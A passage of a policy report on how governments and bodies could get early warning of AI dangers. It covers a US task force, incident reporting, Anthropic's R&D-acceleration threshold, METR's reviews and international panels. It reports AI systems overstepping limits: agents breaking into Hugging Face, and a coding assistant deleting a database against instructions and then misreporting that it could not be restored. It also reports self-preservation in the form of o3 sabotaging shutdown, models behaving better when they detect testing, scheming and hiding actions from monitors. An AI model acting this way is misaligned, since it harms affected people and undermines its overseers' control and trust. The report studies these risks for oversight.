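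The Force also looks after the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in late September. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump calls it "morally binding". The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee oversee the monitoring. They did not promise to notify a regulator of anything and accepted no deadline for reporting problems, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

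### What developers are asked to report

Michael is in charge of the reporting system. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and other problems.

The day after the Force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. These practices are the most detailed guide to what a report might cover. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent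 risk of it. The agencies' examples include unauthorized payments, messages to outsiders and movements of machinery, so an agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything.

These definitions are much broader than California's. They would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the practices are voluntary.

The definition also depends on whether a person directed the agent's actions, which the reporter may not know. If a criminal hides malicious instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the case is not primarily a control incident. This distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but it is a poor way to decide who should be told about an attack first. Hugging Face, for example, could not have said in July whether a person had directed the agents.

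Officials have sometimes talked as if reporting were already mandatory. Hoefer recounts that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents. But a week later Clayton cited the same case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so the Force had not yet decided to require it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had announced no such requirement by mid-November.

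### Threats in October and leniency in November

In October the Force relied on threats. Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", and Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) likewise found that the Force was concentrating on using existing law.

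On November 12 the Force's members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story published by CNA. The Force then encouraged regulators not to punish some of the companies involved. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the limits on liability would last 12 months and might be extended, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The official said regulators' old standards for acting against companies after a cyberattack might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing what they know.

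Accounts differ on which companies the relief would cover. Bloomberg's report, as described secondhand, presents it as a way to get AI companies to come forward. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes the Force's guidance and describes relief for companies that are attacked because AI has overwhelmed their defenses. The guidance refers to organizations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". Geller's account is more likely to be right, and it also fits what Reuters reported about banks and energy companies. If so, a bank that an AI agent broke into could report the attack with less fear of its regulator, but the company that built the agent would get no new protection.

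Encouraging victims to report is worthwhile because they may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did. But a victim rarely knows why an agent attacked or whether the same model is misbehaving elsewhere. The evidence on both questions is in the developer's records, and in October the Force told developers to expect liability.

The relief is also limited because the Force can only urge regulators to hold back, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue. Companies that share information about cyber threats have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some legal claims. In September Congress extended that law only until early December.

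### Offices that hold part of the evidence

Several other federal offices would see signs of a dangerous AI system. Some of their duties come from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to IAPS, an AI policy institute. The government would also use classified tests to identify the models that most need attention, and developers could voluntarily give the government early access to those models, according to GRC Report's *White House Unveils AI Security Framework Built on Industry Cooperation*.

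The table lists the main offices. The last column is an inference from the work each one does.

| Office | Role in AI danger | What it might notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, Commerce Department | Tests models | A dangerous ability in a model that a developer lets it test |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse | A flaw in widely used software |
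| NSA | Advises the clearinghouse, helps write security practices | A foreign government attacking with AI |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Advises the clearinghouse, helps write security practices | An attack on a power company |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the clearinghouse, helps lead work on the accord | Gaps between other agencies' work |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes crimes committed with AI | A criminal group using AI agents |
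| Federal Trade Commission | Can act against companies over unsafe products | A company's misleading safety claims |
| President's science advisers | Report once on AI risk | A trend across several fields |
| Michael's office at the Pentagon | Designs incident reporting | A developer losing control of an agent |

The first of these offices, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the government's main tester of AI models. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one. The American center has very little money for the number of models it might have to examine, although the British institute can test American models too.

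The Justice Department has a narrow role. Trump told its prosecutors to prioritize cases such as the use of AI agents to break into computers, but his executive order created no new criminal liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Prosecutors are looking for people who misuse AI, so they may have nobody to charge if an agent breaks into a computer on its own.

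Suppose that in one week the Commerce center finds that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into payment software, the clearinghouse receives a report of a flaw in that software, and a small bank tells its regulator about odd payments. Together these would be alarming, but each would reach a different office. Michael's system would help if it combined all three, but so far officials have described it mainly as a channel for reports from AI companies.

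More channels are on the way. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry are to identify risks together and decide which to deal with first. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares it to another planned channel, a center for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats across critical infrastructure. Washington likewise set up several overlapping bodies to pool threat reports after September 11.

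The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration had weakened its ability to oversee AI by gutting agencies. The Force puts four busy officials above the agencies, which does not answer that criticism. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were supposed to lead work on the accord together, but Clayton has since become acting National Cyber Director. Until the Senate confirms a successor, he fills both roles, and the work lacks one of the few officials who might have questioned his judgement.

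### The December deadlines and the bills in Congress

On December 3, the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that they set dates for four central goals of the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it would check that its models do not reach computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

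These measures would address the slowest step in the summer's incidents, because a company that monitors its agents closely should notice a breach sooner. But none of the four goals requires anyone to tell the government about a danger. In October Kupor suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the power to check, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work. Under the December deadlines, an auditor who found a serious danger could still be left to report it only to the company that hired him.

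At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated a government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages and payments secure, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be correct, but it gives little information about threats a year or two away. The companies' agreement adds little independent support because the discoveries are their own.

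Congress could make reporting compulsory, but bills on incident reporting and on overseeing advanced models have stalled. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers and may push for tougher oversight, though Trump could veto their bills.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, so the auditor in the example would have someone to tell.

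A company that the law would regulate wrote the draft, which is an obvious weakness. The draft would override some state laws on incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a dangerous model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A single national rule might still be better than several state offices that each see a few reports. It is an early draft, and several other proposals compete with it.

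### Whether the Force owns the warning

The Force has poor access to information because companies decide what to send it. Ferguson's commission can demand documents when it investigates a company, but it does so to find out whether someone broke the law, often long after the event. His presence on the Force may even discourage candid reports, because an engineer who tells the Force about a near miss is also telling the head of an agency that could take action against her employer.

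The members' duty is broader than warning and may be temporary. They have to coordinate policy, make recommendations and maintain progress on the accord, on top of their other jobs. Michael's reporting system could become somebody's permanent responsibility, but the Force would have to specify whose, and who has to read the reports every day and judge what they mean.

The Super Intelligence Force is in an excellent position to deliver a warning. No earlier body in this history had a more direct route to the President, and Clayton can also speak to him as Director of National Intelligence. But Clayton still has to persuade Trump, who told a technology conference by telephone in September that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax". IBTimes UK reports that Trump also conceded that "we have to be careful", so he may not be entirely closed to persuasion.

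The Force's accountability is weak. Trump created it without legislation, and it answers to him and Wiles. Congress can question Clayton because he is also Director of National Intelligence, but has not required the Force to record which warnings it received or what it did about them. A later president could abolish the Force as easily as Clapper abolished the warning officer's post.

### Warning about AI and winning at it

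Trump asked the Force to keep America ahead in AI and also expects it to learn of AI's dangers. When an interviewer raised the two aims in October, Kupor answered for the administration that "the goal is to make sure that we continue to win", and to do so responsibly. He argued that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. Clayton wants candid talks that keep the government informed without "holding people back". Truthout's *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* quotes a September post in which Trump promised to "cherish" the industry, "help it, and watch over it, as it grows".

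For many dangers this answer is good enough. Repairing the State Department's visa website did not require giving up a lead in AI, and a company will find it harder to sell agents that keep breaking into other people's computers. Falling behind a rival could also be dangerous, and an official responsible for both risks can compare them. Trump may take an alarm more seriously from someone he knows wants American companies to succeed.

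But suppose a developer tells Michael that its newest model has learned to hide its actions from the software that monitors it, and that fixing this would mean stopping work for six months. Clayton could warn Trump without recommending a pause, since a warning only has to make a decision possible. But he would know that the warning made a pause more likely, and he is also responsible for keeping the lead. If the evidence were ambiguous, he would have a reason to wait for more. Turner's war planners in 1941 and the CIA's Counterterrorist Center in 2001 also had to judge dangers while spending most of their time on other work.

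Michael has a similar conflict, because he would receive the frontier developers' confessions while relying on them to supply the AI he is spreading through his department. In May he said 1.5 million people there were using AI, up from about 80,000 before he took the job nearly a year earlier, according to the Department of War's *Senior DOW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up 1,775%* (2026).

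The June order shows how the administration has balanced the two aims before. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that Trump refused to sign an earlier version because he feared it would stifle innovation. Less than two weeks later he signed a version whose only substantive change was to cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes the delay and softer wording as support for the view that technology executives have an "astonishing sway" over the White House. Trump did not abandon safety entirely, since he kept some early access, but he gave government testers two-thirds less time to find a problem.

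The Force can keep both aims if someone else judges the danger. A small staff outside the Force could read the incident reports, judge how serious each danger is, and send its estimates to Clayton and Congress at the same time. Clayton could add that a danger was worth accepting, but he could not soften the estimate before Congress saw it.

### Dangers that produce no incident

A reporting system built around breaches and hacks works best when something visibly goes wrong. Some of the most serious dangers might not look like incidents until very late. A model could become steadily better at helping people design biological weapons without anyone misusing it. Another could behave well whenever it detected a test, so its developer would notice nothing to report. A company could hand more of its safety checks to AI systems, one reasonable step at a time, until no employee could tell whether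 the checks still worked.

The October practices would catch some hidden problems, because they cover near misses and ask companies to assess risks before they start training or testing. The June order's early access to unreleased models could catch others, but the order was mainly a response to cyberattacks, and a developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before it plans to release it. The science advisers' report should cover biological weapons and the control of models. It could provide strategic warning, but a single report will soon be out of date because the field changes every few months.

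Some failures will also happen on the customer's side, where the developer may never see them. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at an American special operations command used AI to work out what a Chinese ship was carrying. According to CNN reporting cited by Truthout, the AI wrongly indicated parts for a nuclear weapon, and the military sent aircraft and prepared to board the ship before anyone found the mistake. A source told CNN that it "almost started a war". The AI had given a wrong answer without breaking into anything or escaping anyone's control, so the error would not count as a control incident under the October practices. The people who knew about it worked for the Pentagon.

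## Indicator lists for an AI catastrophe

Unlike an incident report, an indicator list should help before something goes wrong. Researchers and AI companies have now tried to write lists for AI like those the Watch Committee's staff used for the Soviet Union.

### How the danger differs from an army

The Soviet lists assumed that leaders in Moscow would decide to attack and then prepare. Some AI catastrophes would also begin with a human plan, for example if terrorists used a model to design a pathogen. But people could lose control of AI systems without anyone intending it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system undermines the people overseeing it. In the passive form, people stop overseeing it in any meaningful way, so there is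 no plan for an analyst to discover.

An AI catastrophe may not have a single day of attack either. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, argues that AI research is unlikely to become automated in one recognizable event, and that the change will happen almost entirely out of public view.

Embassy staff in Moscow could see a closed subway station from the street, but nobody outside an AI company can see how much of its research AI is doing. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of this work companies have automated. Unlike the Cold War watchers, developers can read their systems' logs and test them thousands of times, but it is difficult to get what they learn to anyone else.

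Analysts also knew what a Soviet exercise looked like because they had watched many. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody knows whether models deceive their testers more often before one. Analysts using Grabo's method can therefore only guess how much to revise their probabilities. Normal model behavior also changes every few months, as developers train new models.

### Seven signs of losing control

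*AI Loss of Control Risk* comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which held four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers in 2025. Its authors define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They propose seven indicators:

- *Scheming.* A model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow instructions.
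- *Manipulation.* It exploits vulnerable users, or works with other AI systems to get around human control.
- *Deception.* It systematically gives people false beliefs.
- *Self-preservation.* It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorized resource acquisition.* It obtains access, data or help that nobody allowed it to have.
- *Goal misgeneralization.* It has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but leads it astray elsewhere.
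- *Drift.* Its safe behavior gradually degrades after release.

They also describe eleven kinds of evidence that these behaviors are occurring, which they call indications, as Patton did. Most of it dates from 2025 or earlier. In one case, a coding assistant deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and falsely said nobody could restore the data. In another, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

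The report's warning scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any of the behaviors, to level 5, where controls have failed and remedies don't work. The behaviors appear only in research at level 1 and occasionally in products at level 2. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across products, and level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

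Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest how to detect some of the behaviors. For instance, unexpected network connections may reveal that a model is acquiring resources. But they do not say who should watch for each behavior. They also attach no response to any level, so an official who learned that the world had moved from level 2 to level 3 would know that the danger had grown, but not what anyone had agreed to do about it. They leave remedies to later publications.

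The levels are also hard to apply. The conditions for level 4 include three or more indicators in one case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. By the paper's account, the coding assistant's behavior met all three, yet the paper calls the case isolated and quickly contained. Level 4 may also be meant to require widespread incidents, but the wording is unclear. The Hugging Face attack is just as hard to place. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into a real company. The paper takes no position on today's level.

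A more basic problem is that the seven behaviors are symptoms, which may not be observed before a catastrophe. Soviet commanders had to move their divisions before invading, so full barracks were reassuring. A model could cause a disaster without first being caught deceiving anyone, so an absence of observed deception is much less reassuring.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Developers' own safety policies come closer to a complete indicator list because they link observations to promised responses. They do this through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or rates of progress at which a developer says it will take certain precautions.

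In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains one such threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for a model to become able to replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" its AI to progress as much in one year as it normally would in two. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model leaves less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next.

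In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

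METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

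On November 10, Anthropic said that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, and did not claim that any current model met the threshold. The announcement appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities rules, which require companies to describe risks to investors, seem to have done more than any AI law to publicize this warning.

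If METR's earlier date is right, the warning came almost four months late. Anthropic had admitted in the same prospectus that it had recognized a past acceleration only after it happened.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this point to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic checks of whether its models' goals match its own, and risk reports that outsiders will review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal as complete. By October 6, the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, meant to match or exceed what participants in its public bug bounties could find. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

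Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced stronger measures (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and The Straits Times does not link either measure to the threshold. These measures may be the most useful things Anthropic did in November, but nobody could have counted on them beforehand. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

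### How well the measurements work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, quotes METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. The confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the estimate was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. An analyst could not tell from this measure whether a later model was slightly better or several times better.

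The AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that METR would be nowhere near its limit if it demanded 95 per cent reliability. At an 80 per cent success rate, the same model's horizon was under four hours. thezvi replies that scores at very high reliability depend heavily on a few tasks, some of them short, that every model has trouble with. The right standard depends on the danger. A hacker who can make five independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, has only about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of failing at all of them. A company that lets AI run its safety checks needs far higher reliability on each attempt.

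Measurements of AI's hacking skill go out of date quickly. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cyber capabilities double every five months. At that rate, a six-month-old result would understate current ability by a factor of about 2.3. The UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos Preview it first examined and the final one, so even a recent test may have been run on a weaker model than the one in use.

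Outsiders were also poorly placed to notice Anthropic's acceleration. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it shows up clearly only when the company's unreleased models are included. In August, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI still showed no recent speedup. Even METR could publish only part of what it saw, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, but the redactions leave readers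 relying on METR's judgement.

Asking employees cannot replace measuring the models. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's measured progress had only about doubled.

A different kind of error occurs when a model recognizes a test and behaves better because of it, which can make the model look safer than it is. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often noticed they were being evaluated and took fewer covert actions when they did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not repeat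 its tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither.

### A short list, with the gaps marked

The table combines signs from the Institute for Security and Technology's report and Anthropic's threshold with the reporting rules in California and Europe. The last row is illustrative. "Empty" means none of the laws and policies described so far fills the cell.

| What someone could observe | Who sees it first | Who has to be told | Action agreed beforehand |
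|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace of a developer's research | The developer | **Empty** (Anthropic told investors) | Anthropic: more monitoring, security work and checks on its models |
| A model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it | The developer or an outside tester | California, in some cases of deception | **Empty** |
| An agent enters a computer system without permission | The developer or the system's owner | The EU's AI Office, if the breach is serious | **Empty** |
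| A model disables a shutdown mechanism | The developer or an outside tester | **Empty** | Google DeepMind: protocols in its own safety policy |
| Engineers approve AI-written changes they do not understand | The developer's staff | **Empty** | **Empty** |

A developer would probably do something in each of these cases, but officials cannot know what it would do and would have no promise to hold it to. Robert Gates's 1992 rule for the intelligence agencies suggests a modest way to fill the last column. A developer could promise to answer each observation in writing by a fixed date, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing.

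### What the Institute for Progress wants the government to see

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded in August with 23 recommendations. It found good evidence that companies are automating their research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up AI development or how dangerous it will be. It therefore recommended measures that would be worth taking even if the danger proved small.

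Several of them concern what the government can see. Fist and colleagues want developers to disclose five kinds of information:

- the science behind AI progress in general;
- how well AI can do particular research tasks;
- how far each company has automated its own research;
- how each company manages the risks, including any incidents;
- the principles each company trains its models to follow.

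They want Congress to require disclosures about risk management, incidents and models' principles, and to protect whistleblowers. But they would make publishing the first three kinds voluntary, though these include the figures that would show a threshold approaching. They argue that publishing industry-wide technical figures would do little harm, because frontier developers in America and China probably already know most of them. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it disagrees, at least about its own details. Confidential reports to the government would largely avoid that dispute, because rivals would not read them.

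Two bills from last summer would require such reports. The FRONTIER Act would have developers regularly send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can materially accelerate AI research "when unprompted", so reports on the indicator in the table's first row would have a recipient set by law. But METR found that most of Anthropic's speedup came from people using AI as an assistant, so a rule about unprompted models might have missed it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting could win enough votes to override a veto, which takes 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House.

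The Institute for Progress also wants the Commerce Department's testing center to have at least $84 million a year, more than five times its present budget, and to advise senior officials directly. If a developer crossed certain thresholds, the institute would have the government encourage it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. The institute has not set the thresholds, which is the hard part, and encouragement may not be enough for a company that fears losing its lead.

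### False alarms and gaming

Adding indicators, like adding warning offices, produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests each new model for all seven behaviors on the Institute for Security and Technology's list, and each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 30 per cent of harmless models will fail at least one test (1 − 0.95⁷). Developers would not tolerate stopping work every time, and engineers would soon learn to explain the results away. As with the warning offices, a single flag should lead only to a small step, such as a second test by different people.

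Gaming is harder to prevent. Anthropic wrote its own threshold, updated it this year, collected the data and decided when it had met the threshold, whereas the Soviet Union did not write the Watch Committee's list. A company that would have to stop work at a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't reached it. Anthropic had promised only a mild response, which may have made candor easier. A company selling shares might even benefit from telling investors that its research is speeding up, although METR's findings make it unlikely that Anthropic was merely boasting.

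An outside body could reduce this problem by setting the thresholds, running some of the tests itself and keeping their details secret. Secrecy would make it harder for a company to train a model to pass. It would help less against a model that has learned what tests generally look like, so the testers would also need records of how the model behaves during ordinary work, which only the developer has.

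## International scientific panels and observatories for AI risk

Most governments have even less access to the evidence than American officials do. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Most other countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports. They will often depend on an international body to warn them. Several such bodies study AI risk, but none is responsible for issuing urgent warnings.

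### Assessment, observation and alert

Different organizations handle different parts of climate and weather warning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988, reviews published research every few years and tells governments how the climate is changing. Stations such as the one on Mauna Loa in Hawaii measure carbon dioxide continuously. The weather service, rather than the IPCC or these stations, warns a town that a hurricane will arrive that night.

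A scientific assessment panel, such as the IPCC, is a body of experts that periodically summarizes the evidence for governments without setting policy. An observatory continuously collects and publishes data on a risk. An alert service immediately tells particular people that something has gone wrong. Assessments can give strategic warning and alerts give tactical warning, while an observatory supplies data for both. An annual report is no help against an AI agent that is already breaking into computers, though governments that have founded a panel may think they have arranged to be warned.

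### What exists at the end of 2026

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio write it, and the UK AI Security Institute provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Because a yearly report dates quickly, the experts also publish short updates. The second update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*, lists an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The advisers give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy.

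The UN has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on subjects they choose. They summarize existing research, do not cover military uses of AI, and have no right to see a company's records.

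The United States objected to the panel. According to the Inquirer, an American official said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The objection hardly applies to this panel, which cannot inspect anyone, give orders or recommend policy.

A more serious concern is whether the panel is independent of AI companies. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the panel also has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed. The resolution does require members to disclose such ties.

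The OECD runs an incident monitor that collects press articles and uses AI to summarize them. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) appeared there on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The monitor later posted at least three more entries on the same attack, including the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which added that the agents had posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site. The OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* lists a speech by Anthropic's chief executive as an AI "hazard". The monitor is a useful index of news coverage, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail, because it can include speeches and count one attack four times.

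In November 2024, nine countries, including the United States and Britain, and the European Union formed a network of their AI institutes, the public bodies that test models. Members run joint exercises to make their test methods comparable. Some can test models before release, which neither scientific panel can do, but they need developers' permission.

| Body | Main job | Who takes part | What it can see | What it produces |
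|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Assessment | Independent experts, with government advisers | Published research | A yearly report and updates |
| UN panel | Assessment | 40 experts | Published research and informal advice | A yearly report and briefs |
| OECD monitor | Observation | OECD staff | News articles | A public database |
| Network of institutes | Shared test methods | National testing bodies | Models that developers offer its members | Joint tests and guidance |
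| US-China channel | Alert | Two governments | What developers tell each government | Nothing public so far |

### The proposals of 2023

Many of these ideas date from the year after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such a body would inspect AI systems, restrict how companies used them and require audits.

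That July, Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues published *The Case for a Global AI Observatory*. Their observatory would keep a standard database of incidents, a register of the most important AI systems, and figures on where companies were spending money and using AI. It would combine this observation with assessment by writing an annual report and offering governments options for laws. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, separated the functions more carefully, with one body to build scientific consensus, another to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third to spread access to AI, and a fourth to do safety research.

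In October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and five others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety modeled on the IPCC. It would tell governments what AI could do and what was probably coming, but would not do its own research or recommend policies. The seven included Dario Amodei and Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission's staff.

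Governments have mostly built assessment bodies. The Bletchley summit commissioned the safety report weeks after Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal, and a UN advisory body recommended a panel in 2024. The OECD's monitor is only a partial counterpart to the proposed observatory. The observatory's register of important systems has no close equivalent, and nobody has built an inspectorate.

### Climate reports and AI releases

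The IPCC's last full assessment cycle ran from October 2015, two months before OpenAI's founders announced the company, to March 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its cycles usually take six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, partly because experts and governments review the drafts and governments approve the summaries. Review and approval make the reports hard to dismiss, and a few years' delay matters less when the climate changes over decades.

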